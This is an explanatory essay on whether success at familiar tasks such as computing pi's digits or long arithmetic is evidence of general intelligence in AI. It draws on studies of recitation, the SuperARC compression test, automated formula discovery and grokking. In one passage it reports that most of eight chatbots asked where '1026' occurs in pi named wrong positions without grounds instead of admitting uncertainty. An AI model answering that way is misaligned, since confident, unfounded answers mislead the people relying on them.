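# Does computing digits of pi, or running any well-known algorithm, show general intelligence in AI?

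## What the dispute is about and how to weigh a test result

A large language model is an AI system that produces text one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers often judge how capable these models are by giving them problems with known answers, such as sums, logic puzzles, exam questions and programming tasks. Many of these problems are old, and the models were trained on books and websites that explain how to solve them. People who study AI disagree about whether success on such problems is a sign of progress toward general intelligence.

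When a model correctly prints the first 1,000 digits of pi, an observer who sees only the output cannot tell whether it reproduced stored digits (recitation) or carried out the steps of a procedure (execution). Both are possible, because many web pages list the digits and mathematicians published algorithms for computing them centuries ago. Neither recitation nor execution would settle whether the model can use what it learned on one kind of problem to solve another kind. That ability, transfer, is a large part of what people mean when they call an intelligence general.

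### Two contested terms

General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of problems, including kinds that a system's training did not prepare it for. A machine with this ability is called an artificial general intelligence (AGI). A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought.

Both terms have rival definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The paper also describes a 2023 dispute over a research team's claim to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. Both sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

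The most formal definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed in 2007 to score an agent by its average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Computing pi is one of these infinitely many tasks. Legg, Hutter and other Google DeepMind researchers give more practical definitions in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must outperform large groups of human experts in virtually every domain, where such a group might be tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), sets a lower bar, requiring only that a superintelligence greatly exceed "the cognitive performance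 of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

Other definitions are based on the labor market. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists one that counts a machine as AGI once it can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differing definitions.

The definitions of superintelligence agree that excellence in a single field is not enough. Genewein and colleagues explicitly rule out AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Ordinary computers have beaten every human at computing pi for decades, and nobody calls them superintelligent. The choice of definition matters more for general intelligence. If AGI means being able to do a long list of tasks that humans can do, success at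 any familiar task on the list is some evidence of it, but if AGI means coping with the unfamiliar, such success is at best indirect evidence.

### What "in the training data" can mean

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Santa Fe Institute scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how developers train a language model. The model receives text with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the strengths of the model's connections to make the missing word more probable. Developers repeat this over a vast body of web pages, books and transcripts. They then train the model further to hold conversations, follow instructions and write code, partly by having human workers pick the best of several answers.

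Suppose one of those web pages lists the digits of pi. After "3.1415" the right continuation is "9", and storing the digits is one way to get it right. Working them out would be another, and the training procedure rewards both alike. So the remark that a task "was in the training data" leaves a good deal open. It can mean any of these:

1. The answer was there, as on a page of pi's digits. Recitation is enough for success.
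2. A description of the method was there, such as a textbook passage that gives a series for pi and explains how to sum it. The model still has to turn the description into steps and carry them out.
3. Worked examples were there, such as sums with every intermediate line written out. The model has to follow the same pattern with different numbers.
4. Only related material was there: algebra in general, say, and other problems from the same field. Success then takes transfer.

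A task is familiar if its answers or the method for solving it appear often in the training data, and novel if the data contain neither the answer nor a directly applicable method. Familiarity is a matter of degree, and it is often hard to determine because the data sets are enormous and developers seldom publish them. Researchers use the term "contamination" when the training data include a test's own questions or answers, which is a common problem with published tests. People who say that a model has "seen" a task often imply that the data contained the answer, even when they know only that the data contained the method.

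In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied which training documents models draw on when they answer questions. They gave two models from the company Cohere 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions (two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, linear equations). For every response, they estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had made it more or less likely. With the smaller model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions among the 500 most influential documents for each question; with the larger model, they found 30%. They almost never found the answers to the mathematics questions this way, even when those answers appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Instead, they found documents that showed how to do the calculation, in formulas or in code. A document that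 influenced the response to one slope problem also tended to influence the responses to the others.

That is decent evidence that these models were not looking up their answers. But the models were small by today's standards, and the researchers used only kinds of problem that the models already got right at least 80% of the time. The generalization they observed also stayed within a single kind of problem, as when a method for slopes helped with other slopes.

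Even when the method is in the training data, a model may be able to state it but not use it. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of memorization in language models, distinguishes two ways a model can memorize an algorithm. The model can hold it as a description, a series of steps it can repeat, or as a behavior, which its internal computation carries out. Plenty of schoolchildren can state the rule for long division and still get the sums wrong, or get them right without being able to state the rule. Asking a model to explain an algorithm tests only for the description. Testing for the behavior requires giving the model new inputs and checking its outputs.

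### Three views of a familiar success

The current argument took shape around a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their case at some length and drew replies from philosophers.

Tim Maudlin's argument amounts to the view that familiar tasks are irrelevant to whether an AI is intelligent. He wrote that a large enough look-up table could in principle handle any task that consists of typed questions and typed answers, and no one would call the table intelligent. Good output alone therefore doesn't prove intelligence. We can fairly infer intelligence from the same output in a person because we know roughly what kind of thing produced it. Maudlin compares this to a shopper who can recognize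 fruit at a glance until he learns that people have been making convincing fakes. His argument applies to any output taken alone, but it is strongest for familiar tasks because a look-up table consists of stored answers. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, dismisses familiar tasks for a different reason, because he equates intelligence with efficiency in acquiring new skills.

A more moderate view is that success on familiar tasks is real but weak evidence of general intelligence, and a poor guide to performance on novel problems. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to inferring general intelligence from performance on "individual, often well-known tasks". They grant that a general intelligence would presumably score well on such tasks, but consider a good score far from sufficient for AGI. One reason for caution,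 given in Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review, is that exams written for people tacitly assume the candidate has not memorized large portions of the internet.

The third view is that learning a general procedure from examples is itself substantial evidence. Engineers put the procedure for multiplication into a pocket calculator, but nobody wrote one into a language model. If the model can multiply, it learned how from text, and a process that can extract one procedure from text may extract many. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument. It argues that to predict the next word of a medical report, a model has to estimate what happened to the patient, which is harder than writing down what a doctor observed. It adds that training reinforces whatever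 works, whether or not a human ever thought of it, and gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the best human Go players after three days of playing against itself with no human games to copy.

AlphaGo Zero is an awkward example, though, because it learned superb procedures but could only play Go. So the argument also needs a criterion of breadth, which Chen and his co-authors supply. According to Erika Johnson's University of California account of their comment, they look for abilities across many domains, with strong performance in each. They agree that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence. In the passages that Daily Nous quotes, they also insist that no single test is decisive but that "evidence accumulates", in machines as in people.

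Someone who thinks familiar tasks are irrelevant and someone who thinks they are weak evidence will both think little better of a model that gets the 1,000 digits of pi right. They will disagree if the model gets the digits wrong. Someone who considers the task irrelevant has to disregard the failure too, but if general intelligence entails competence at such tasks, the failure is evidence against it, possibly strong evidence.

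### Weighing a pass and a failure

Likelihood ratios make the disagreement more precise. A result's likelihood ratio is its probability if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The odds on the hypothesis after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio near 1 barely changes them.

The numbers in this example are invented. An observer thinks a system has a 20% chance of being general, or odds of 1 to 4. On a familiar task, a general system would pass 99% of the time and a non-general one 95%. On a novel task, the pass rates would be 60% and 5%.

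| Task and result | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the system is general |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, pass | 99/95, about 1.04 | from 20% to about 21% |
| Familiar, failure | 1/5, or 0.2 | from 20% to about 5% |
| Novel, pass | 60/5, or 12 | from 20% to 75% |
| Novel, failure | 40/95, about 0.42 | from 20% to about 10% |

Passing the familiar task is almost no evidence of general intelligence, because almost every system passes, general or not. Failing it is rare for both kinds of system but five times rarer for a general one, so a failure cuts the estimate to a quarter of what it was. With these numbers, failing the familiar task lowers the estimate more than failing the novel one, which even a general system would fail 40% of the time.

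The two possible estimates after the test, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the starting 20%. So if a failure would lower the estimate, a pass must raise it, at least slightly. It is therefore inconsistent to claim, as critics often do, that a botched sum is evidence against general intelligence but a correct sum is no evidence for it. A critic who makes the first claim can still argue that a correct sum is only weak evidence.

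Chen and his co-authors suspect a double standard, since people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. But the standard can fairly differ, because the likelihood ratio of a test result depends on how often a candidate without general ability would pass. Humans without general ability would seldom pass a bar exam, while systems without it might often pass if they were trained on a library of past papers. The objection to the machine's score therefore rests on its training data, and it loses force wherever the questions are really new.

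It is harder to say how much evidence many successes on familiar tasks provide together. With the numbers above, about sixty such passes would be worth one pass on the novel task if they were independent, but they may not be. If all sixty are explained by developers having gathered training material for each task, the later passes add little to the first. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), from Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, describes the same uncertainty on a larger scale. Scores on different AI tests rise together, even across apparently unrelated fields, which might reflect an underlying general capability or just companies buying good data for one field after another. Epoch AI does report improvement on puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably never trained for, but it considers the picture less clear the further a task is from the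 training data.

People who are impressed by learned procedures can accept all of this and still dispute the 95%. Suppose a test uses fresh numbers, too many for stored answers to help, and a non-general system would pass only half the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 2 and raises the estimate from 20% to 33%, a sizable shift for a familiar task. Whether that shift is justified depends on how easily a system with no wider ability can learn the procedure.

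The large effect of a failure also depends on the assumption that a general system would rarely fail. If it failed 5% of the time, like the non-general system, neither a pass nor a failure would help distinguish the two. For pi, the assumption can be entirely wrong. A person of ordinary general intelligence who had to give 1,000 digits from memory would almost certainly fail, while a look-up table would not. If the same person had a computer and an afternoon, a failure would be surprising. A wrong digit from a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what tools and how much time it had.

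## Computing digits of pi

Pi is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. It begins 3.14159, and its digits never end or settle into a repeating cycle. A language model can do at least five different things with them, which differ a good deal as evidence of general intelligence:

1. recite digits that it has stored;
2. write a well-known program for a computer to run;
3. carry out a known method in text, step by step, without tools;
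4. recognize an unlabeled string of digits as the output of a rule;
5. find a formula for pi that nobody had before.

### How people and machines calculate pi

Around 250 BCE Archimedes proved that pi lies between 223/71 and 22/7 by squeezing a circle between polygons. Later mathematicians replaced the polygons with infinite series. John Machin's formula of 1706 suits calculation by hand:

π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239)

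The arctangent of a small number x equals x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − x⁷/7 and so on. With x = 1/5, each term is more than 25 times smaller than the one before, so each adds about 1.4 correct digits. With x = 1/239, each adds almost five. Four terms for 1/5 and one term for 1/239 give pi as 3.14159.

William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, calculated 607 decimals of pi and published them in 1853, as Samora recounts in *The Afterlife of Pi* (2026). He used Machin's formula and made an error at the 528th decimal that nobody noticed until the 1940s. In 1949 ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, used the same formula to produce 2,037 digits in about 70 hours.

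Stanley Rabinowitz and Stan Wagon published a method in 1995 that uses only whole numbers of modest size. They called it a spigot because the digits drip out one at a time. It starts from this way of writing pi:

π = 2 + 1/3 × (2 + 2/5 × (2 + 3/7 × (2 + 4/9 × (2 + …))))

The program keeps a row of cells, one for each 2 in the formula. To get the next digit, it multiplies every cell by ten and then works from right to left. It divides the number in cell i by 2i − 1, leaves the remainder in the cell, multiplies the quotient by i − 1 and carries the result to the cell on the left. In the leftmost cell it divides by 10 instead, and the quotient there is the next digit of pi. With seven cells, the first pass goes like this:

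| Cell | Ten times the cell, plus the carry | Divide by | Quotient | Remainder left in the cell | Carry to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 + 0 = 20 | 13 | 1 | 7 | 1 × 6 = 6 |
| 6 | 20 + 6 = 26 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| 5 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| 4 | 20 + 12 = 32 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| 3 | 20 + 12 = 32 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| 2 | 20 + 12 = 32 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
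| 1 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 10 | **3** | 0 | none |

The next pass starts from the remainders and yields 1. A third pass yields 3 instead of the correct digit, 4, because seven cells are enough for only two digits. Computing n digits requires a row of about 10n/3 cells. Occasionally the leftmost quotient is 10, and the program must add 1 to the previous digit.

People who attempt records use a series that the brothers David and Gregory Chudnovsky published in the late 1980s:

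1/π = 12 × Σ (−1)^k (6k)! (13591409 + 545140134k) / ((3k)! (k!)³ 640320^(3k + 3/2))

Here Σ means the sum over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The first term gives pi to 13 decimal places, and each further term adds about 14 digits. In *From Euler to AI*, Raz, Shalyt and colleagues (2025) trace the method back to a formula by Srinivasa Ramanujan.

In 1995 Simon Plouffe, who was working with David Bailey and Peter Borwein, found a formula of an unusual kind:

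π = Σ (1/16^k) × (4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6))

Because the formula contains powers of 16, a program can use it to compute a base-16 digit of pi far out in the expansion without computing the earlier digits. Plouffe found the formula by computer search, using an algorithm called PSLQ. PSLQ takes a list of numbers, each computed to many decimals, and looks for whole numbers to multiply them by so that the products add up to zero. Plouffe supplied pi and a set of sums involving powers of 16, and the search found the coefficients. The three mathematicians then proved the formula with ordinary calculus.

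Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) confirms the current record of 314 trillion digits. At 14 digits a term, that is about 22 trillion terms. The technology site StorageReview set the record with y-cruncher, a program that Alexander Yee began as a high-school project. Yee reports in *y-cruncher*, his page about the program, that the run took 110 days on one server with 384 processor cores. Recent desktop computers compute a billion digits in about 15 seconds with the same program.

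According to Numberworld's *Records Set by y-cruncher*, a claimed record for digits of pi must be computed with two computationally independent methods or verified in some other way. In *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi*, Yee and Kondo report that they spent 94 days summing the Chudnovsky series for their 2013 record, then 46 hours checking the result with a formula of the Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe type. Hard-drive errors stopped the run five times, and Yee and Kondo had to fix a bug in the program before they could finish.

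The program y-cruncher can compute pi and some other constants, but nothing else. Correct digits are therefore about as likely to come from a system without general intelligence as from one with it, so the digits alone provide almost no evidence either way. Any evidence has to come from how a system that wasn't built to compute pi arrives at the digits.

### Reciting the digits or writing a program

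An experiment from DeepMind shows recitation unusually clearly. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, a language model that can look things up in a database while it writes. The database held up to 1.75 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. RETRO divides a text into chunks of 64 tokens, finds stored passages that resemble the latest chunk, and uses those passages and their continuations to write the next chunk.

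The researchers gave the model the first 100 decimals of pi and let it continue, once with the database and once without. The next ten digits of pi are 8214808651. Without the database, the model wrote 8294049602. It went wrong at the third digit and continued with line after line of wrong digits, grouped in tens like the ones in the prompt. With the database, it copied a long run of correct digits from the passages it had found.

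This is a single sample from a model that is now five years old, but it shows both possibilities. The correct run required finding a page and copying it. The incorrect run produced text that looked like pi but had the wrong digits, which is roughly what to expect from text prediction when a model has neither the digits nor a method for computing them. A model with more storage would get further before it went wrong. Reciting 1,000 digits is therefore evidence about a model's memory and how often those digits appear on the web, but it is little evidence of what the model could do with an unfamiliar problem.

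A model that can run code can compute the digits instead of reciting them. The spigot algorithm fits into a couple of dozen lines in most programming languages, and many examples are online. A model that writes such a program has matched a request to a suitable method and produced working code. That is useful, and RETRO could not do it. But Rabinowitz and Wagon supplied the method, and the computer carries it out. If the program resembles the published ones, the model's own contribution is small. It would be larger if the request didn't mention pi or programs and the model had to work out that its problem called for such a program.

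In February 2025, 張 asked eight chatbots at which position in pi the digits 1026 appear, a test described in *Large Language Models Cannot Tame Pi*. The website Pi-Search gives position 14,678. Seven of the chatbots named seven different positions, from 39 to 176,451, and none matched. The eighth, Claude, gave no answer. According to 張, the chatbots had tried to write a program and failed to run it properly. When told of an online search tool, GPT and Grok used it and got the right answer.

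That was one question, asked informally of models that their developers have since replaced. It mostly measured whether a chatbot had a working tool, and a person's success would depend on that too. It is more worrying that most of the chatbots named a position without good grounds when they could have said they couldn't tell.

### Carrying out the method in text

A model that has no tools and runs the spigot algorithm in writing needs about 334 cells and 100 passes to compute 100 digits, or about 33,400 updates like the seven in the table above. Each update is easy, since the model only has to multiply, add, divide and keep the remainder, but getting all of them right is difficult.

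If p is the chance of getting one update right, and errors occur independently, the chance of getting N updates right is p^N. A model that gets 99.99% of updates right has about a 3.5% chance of computing 100 digits without an error. At 99.999%, the chance is about 72%. For 1,000 digits, the row has ten times as many cells and the program makes ten times as many passes, so the model's error rate would have to be a hundred times lower for the same chance of success. These percentages are calculated from the formula rather than measured on an actual model, but they show how an error rate too small to notice on a single step can make a long calculation likely to fail.

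These estimates also somewhat understate the chance of getting the digits right. Toward the end of the run, the cells on the right no longer affect any digit still to come, so the model could skip about half of the updates. At 99.99% accuracy per update, that raises the chance of a run without errors from 3.5% to about 19%.

Checking helps far more. Suppose the model does every update twice and repeats any on which the two results differ. An error then gets through only if the model makes the same mistake both times. If one in 10,000 updates went wrong and the mistakes were independent, this would cut the chance of a wrong result somewhere in the run from over 96% to less than one in a thousand. A model's mistakes probably aren't that independent, since whatever caused a mistake the first time may well cause it again. Computers depend on checking too. According to Yee, error detection and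 the ability to restart from a saved point have let several record attempts survive even bugs in the program.

Models can also produce only a limited amount of text. If a model used 30 tokens for each update, the full calculation would take about a million tokens, so the model might stop or lose its place even if it understood the method.

This makes a failure hard to interpret. A model that understood the spigot perfectly and got 99.99% of its steps right would still fail most runs. Shanks understood Machin's formula, and nobody concludes from his error at the 528th decimal place that he lacked general intelligence. An examiner would have to look at the steps to tell a slip from a misunderstanding. Isolated errors in otherwise sound work suggest a slip, whereas using the wrong divisor in every pass suggests that the model hasn't grasped the rule.

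Correct digits alone would not show that a model had run the algorithm, because it could fill in the cells with nonsense and still write the right digit from memory at the end of each pass. It would be better to ask for the contents of the cells after, say, the fortieth pass, which few if any web pages list. A model that got those right would have shown that it can carry out a long procedure without a calculator. That is better evidence of general intelligence than reciting digits, especially if the model learned to follow such procedures from text in general and had no special training on this one. But the examiner or the training data would still have supplied the method.

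### Recognizing a rule in unlabeled digits

Now suppose the model receives a string of digits without any explanation and has to work out where they came from. The mathematical theory of this task rests on Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. This length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed amount, however long the string.

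A million zeros have very low complexity, since a one-line loop prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list them. The digits of pi look as random as the coin tosses, but their complexity is low, like that of the zeros. The known digits pass statistical tests of randomness, and ordinary file compression, which exploits repetitions and uneven frequencies, can't detect the rule that generates them. Yet a program of a few hundred characters can print as many of them as we want, given enough time.

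No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If a program outputs a string, the string's complexity is at most the program's length, but no general method can rule out a shorter program. Recognizing a rule therefore means searching for one, with no guarantee of success.

If the string begins 314159, identifying it requires hardly any search and takes no more than reciting it. A stretch from the middle of pi, given without its position, is much harder to identify, but a system could still do it from memory by looking the digits up in a large enough table. If the string instead came from an unpublished rule and the system found that rule, it would have done something like what a scientist does when inferring a law from observations. This would be substantial evidence of a general ability if the system could do it for many kinds of rule.

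### The SuperARC test

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC* (Nature Communications, 2026), tried to turn this idea into a test for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. They use pi as an example of what they are after, a number whose digits show no statistical pattern although a program generates them. The test itself uses short strings of zeros and ones. They gave language models 100 of these and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. They then sorted the answers into four groups:

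- correct answers that express some kind of rule;
- correct answers that merely list the positions of the ones, which they call "ordinal";
- correct answers that merely print the string;
- wrong answers.

The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of rules, position lists and copies among the answers. Wrong answers earn nothing. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the answers of that type compress the strings. It comes from an estimate of the string's complexity divided by an estimate of the formula's, with a mathematical function (the hyperbolic tangent) to keep the result below 1. When the two are equally complex, δ is 0.762. A model that only copies can thus never score above 0.01, and one that only lists positions can never score above 0.1.

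| System | Rules | Position lists | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

GPT-4.5 had the best score of the 28 language models. It reproduced all 100 strings correctly, but it did so by listing positions and found no rule. Many newer models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored zero because every answer they gave was wrong. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have got worse at this kind of reasoning while improving on tests designed around human abilities.

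Their other experiments support the same conclusion. When they asked ChatGPT for programs in seven languages that would print sequences of whole numbers, most of the correct programs simply contained the sequence. They also tested three forecasting models on predicting the last digit of binary strings with a simple structure. Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached the 50% expected from guessing.

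Models did better when the test included sequences of whole numbers. The researchers attribute this to memorization. A model has seen the sequence together with its formula, and recalls the formula when it is given the sequence. They therefore base the main ranking on binary strings alone. Their explanation is plausible, particularly for famous sequences such as the primes or the Fibonacci numbers. But a few whole numbers also carry more information than the same number of binary digits, which makes the rule easier to identify, so a model that was inferring rules should do better on them too. The difference in scores doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Sequences of whole numbers generated by newly invented rules would be a fairer test.

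The comparison with the reference method is weaker than the gap between 0.042 and 1.000 suggests. The method combines two techniques. The coding theorem method runs a huge number of tiny programs in advance and records which strings they print, so it can later supply a program for a given short string. The block decomposition method cuts a longer string into blocks, looks up each block in that record, and adds up the results. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use the same techniques to estimate the complexity of the strings and of the answers, so the reference method's top score is no surprise, and they themselves write that it excels "by design". They also grant that parts of the approach can look like a giant look-up table of small programs, though they deny this of the block decomposition method. To the extent that the reference method is such a table, its perfect score is not a sign of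 intelligence.

The reference method would probably fail on pi. Given limited computing power, the method behaves like ordinary statistics over long distances, as its developers acknowledge. Statistics can't find a pattern in pi's digits, and a program that computes them is almost certainly too long to be among the tiny programs in the record. A chatbot that recognizes 3.14159 and names the constant would do better on that string than the system with the perfect score.

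Another difficulty is that the shortest description of a short string may be a program that just prints it. A program that generated a dozen irregular digits by some rule would usually be longer than one that listed them. Most longer strings can't be shortened much either, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one binary string in 500 has a description at least 10 bits shorter than itself. The researchers divide their binary strings into structured and random ones. For a random string, a copy is about the best possible answer, but the scoring formula gives it at most a hundredth of a point. The prompts were also deliberately minimal. If a model is asked for a formula that reproduces a string, and isn't told that copies hardly count, then a copy does what was asked.

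The zeros are also puzzling. Fifteen of the 28 models got every string wrong, though any of them could surely have copied a short string of digits. Perhaps the newer models attempted real rules and missed by a digit or two, which scores lower than copying. The format of their answers may also have been a problem. Either way, GPT-5.2 and the much older GPT-4o both scored zero, so the table is little help in judging which of them is better at finding rules. The newest models in the table date from late 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

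To check the scores, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the 100 strings. The results hardly changed, so the ranking doesn't depend on a few unusual strings. However, this check can't establish whether the scoring is sensible.

The meaning of a low score also depends on the definition of intelligence. Hector Zenil, who led the work, tells Nautilus in *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that he defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction wherever prediction is possible. Neither the models nor any human comes close to that standard. The result is less informative about general intelligence. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't necessarily expect people to do well on such tests, though they think people could solve them in principle. If most generally intelligent test-takers would also fail, a model's failure is only weak evidence that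 it lacks general intelligence.

These objections weaken the test's scores more than the idea behind it. Zenil values compression because science has repeatedly replaced long lists of observations, such as the positions of the planets, with short laws that predict new ones. If a model could reliably find such laws in unfamiliar data, it would be hard to argue that it was only reciting. Zenil remains skeptical that current models reason at a high level, but he tells Nautilus that the view that pattern matching and more data are enough has turned out "more right than I believed at the beginning".

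### Finding a new formula

A computer search found a new formula for pi, the Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula, in 1995. Plouffe had chosen the terms, and the search algorithm found the coefficients that combine them to give pi. No one thought the algorithm was intelligent, even though finding a new formula for pi seems the most impressive of the five achievements.

Since then, researchers have automated much more of the work. *From Euler to AI* addresses the problem that, after centuries of discovery, nobody knew how many of the formulas for pi were really different. For example, L. J. Lange published one in 1999 that Lord Brouncker had already derived in 1656. Raz and colleagues searched the source text of 455,050 scientific papers and found 121,662 equations containing the symbol for pi, most of which had nothing to do with calculating it. Two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o,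 picked out the likely formulas, and GPT-4o translated them into code. The researchers ran the code and used PSLQ, the algorithm behind Plouffe's discovery, to check that the results gave pi. They did not rely on GPT-4o to identify what each formula was supposed to equal, because it sometimes got this wrong. This left 385 valid formulas.

Some of these differ only in notation. One is the series behind the spigot, π/2 = 1 + 1/3 + (1 × 2)/(3 × 5) + …, and another is the same sum, term by term, written with binomial coefficients. To detect such cases, the system converts each formula into a standard form, a recurrence that calculates each approximation from the ones before it. That reduced the 385 formulas to 153. For less obvious connections, the system compares how fast two formulas approach pi and how accurate their fractions are for their size, then tries to construct an exact transformation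 from one to the other. Finding one proves that the formulas are related. The system connected one of Ramanujan's 1914 formulas with a series from a 2020 paper, and in all it proved relations for 360 of the 385 formulas.

A single mathematical object, a conservative matrix field, generates 166 of them. It consists of a grid with a matrix, a small table of numbers, attached to each step from one point to the next. The matrices satisfy a condition which, for a grid with two directions, reads

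M_X(x, y) × M_Y(x + 1, y) = M_Y(x, y) × M_X(x, y + 1)

so a step right and then up gives the same product as a step up and then right. It follows that every route between two points gives the same result, much as two paths up a hill gain the same height. Each direction of travel through the grid yields a formula. Raz and colleagues used the field for pi to generate a sample of 1,693 distinct formulas. By their measure of speed, which allows for the length of the steps through the grid, the fastest of them converged at twice the rate of the best existing formula in the field.

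Language models did little of the mathematics in this project. They read papers and wrote code, and a purpose-built algorithm did the proofs. The researchers also asked two language models to prove the relations between ten pairs of formulas, chosen from the easier kind. GPT-4o proved two and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview proved five. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

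A formula can also be new without being hard to find. Many of the 1,693 formulas may never have appeared in print, but once the matrix field exists, producing another is a routine calculation, like multiplying two large numbers that nobody has multiplied before. A narrow program can produce thousands of them, so a new formula from such a program is almost no evidence of general intelligence.

Finding the matrix field was harder, as *Algorithm-assisted discovery of an intrinsic order among mathematical constants* (2023) describes. A program called the Ramanujan Machine had generated hundreds of formulas for another constant, e. The researchers generalized these into families, noticed the structure that connected them, and built a similar field for pi by the same process. If a language model without special training in this kind of mathematics generalized the formulas and noticed the structure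 itself, it would be much less likely to be a narrow system.

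## Adding and multiplying long numbers

Every method of computing pi can be reduced to adding, multiplying and dividing whole numbers. Long sums test execution more cleanly than pi does, because an examiner can pick two ten-digit numbers at random, and their sum is almost certainly not on any web page.

There are 9 billion ten-digit numbers, and so about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of them. That is more than 40 million pairs for each of the 1.75 trillion tokens in RETRO's database, so no model can have stored more than a tiny fraction of the answers. The schoolbook method needs a far smaller table. In addition, each column has two digits and perhaps a carried 1, which makes 200 cases to learn (10 × 10 × 2), and the same step is repeated for every column. Multiplication also requires the 100 products of single digits.

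For short numbers this argument fails. There are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, and a model may well have seen all their products.

### Memorizing compared with computing

Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, measured how much harder it is for a network to memorize answers than to compute them. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to add or multiply two numbers between 0 and 127, written in binary. It had about 701,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used three quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network learned addition in fewer than 50 passes through the training data and multiplication in about 250, and it did almost as well on the test pairs.

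Then they kept the addition problems but replaced the answers with random digits, so the network could only memorize them. After 1,000 passes through its training data, it reproduced just 87.8% of the answers there. Its accuracy on the other pairs never rose, as expected with no rule to find. The same network learned real addition at least twenty times faster, so it must have found something much more compact than a table of answers.

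The network probably didn't use the schoolbook method, though. In another run, Maltoni and Ferrara removed from the training data every pair in which both numbers were between 32 and 95. On those pairs the network then got 93.7% of sums and 94.3% of products right, about five or six percentage points worse than before. The gap would hardly have affected a system that worked column by column, because every combination of binary digits and carry also occurs in other sums. The researchers think the network converts the digits into internal quantities, estimates the result in much the same way as fitting a curve to data, and converts the estimate back into digits. Such a curve would be least reliable where the data are missing.

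### Addition on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in detail what one small network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where the hour after 112 is 0, so 100 + 50 makes 37. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of the training pairs right and nearly all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the others climbed to almost 100%.

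By then it was using this method:

1. It turns each number into an angle, with 14/113 of a full turn for each unit. Ignoring whole turns, 100 becomes 44/113 of a turn and 50 becomes 22/113.
2. It adds the angles, which gives 66/113. The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, so it uses the rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching rule for the sine.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the sum. The angle for 37 is also 66/113, so 37 gets the highest possible score, 1.
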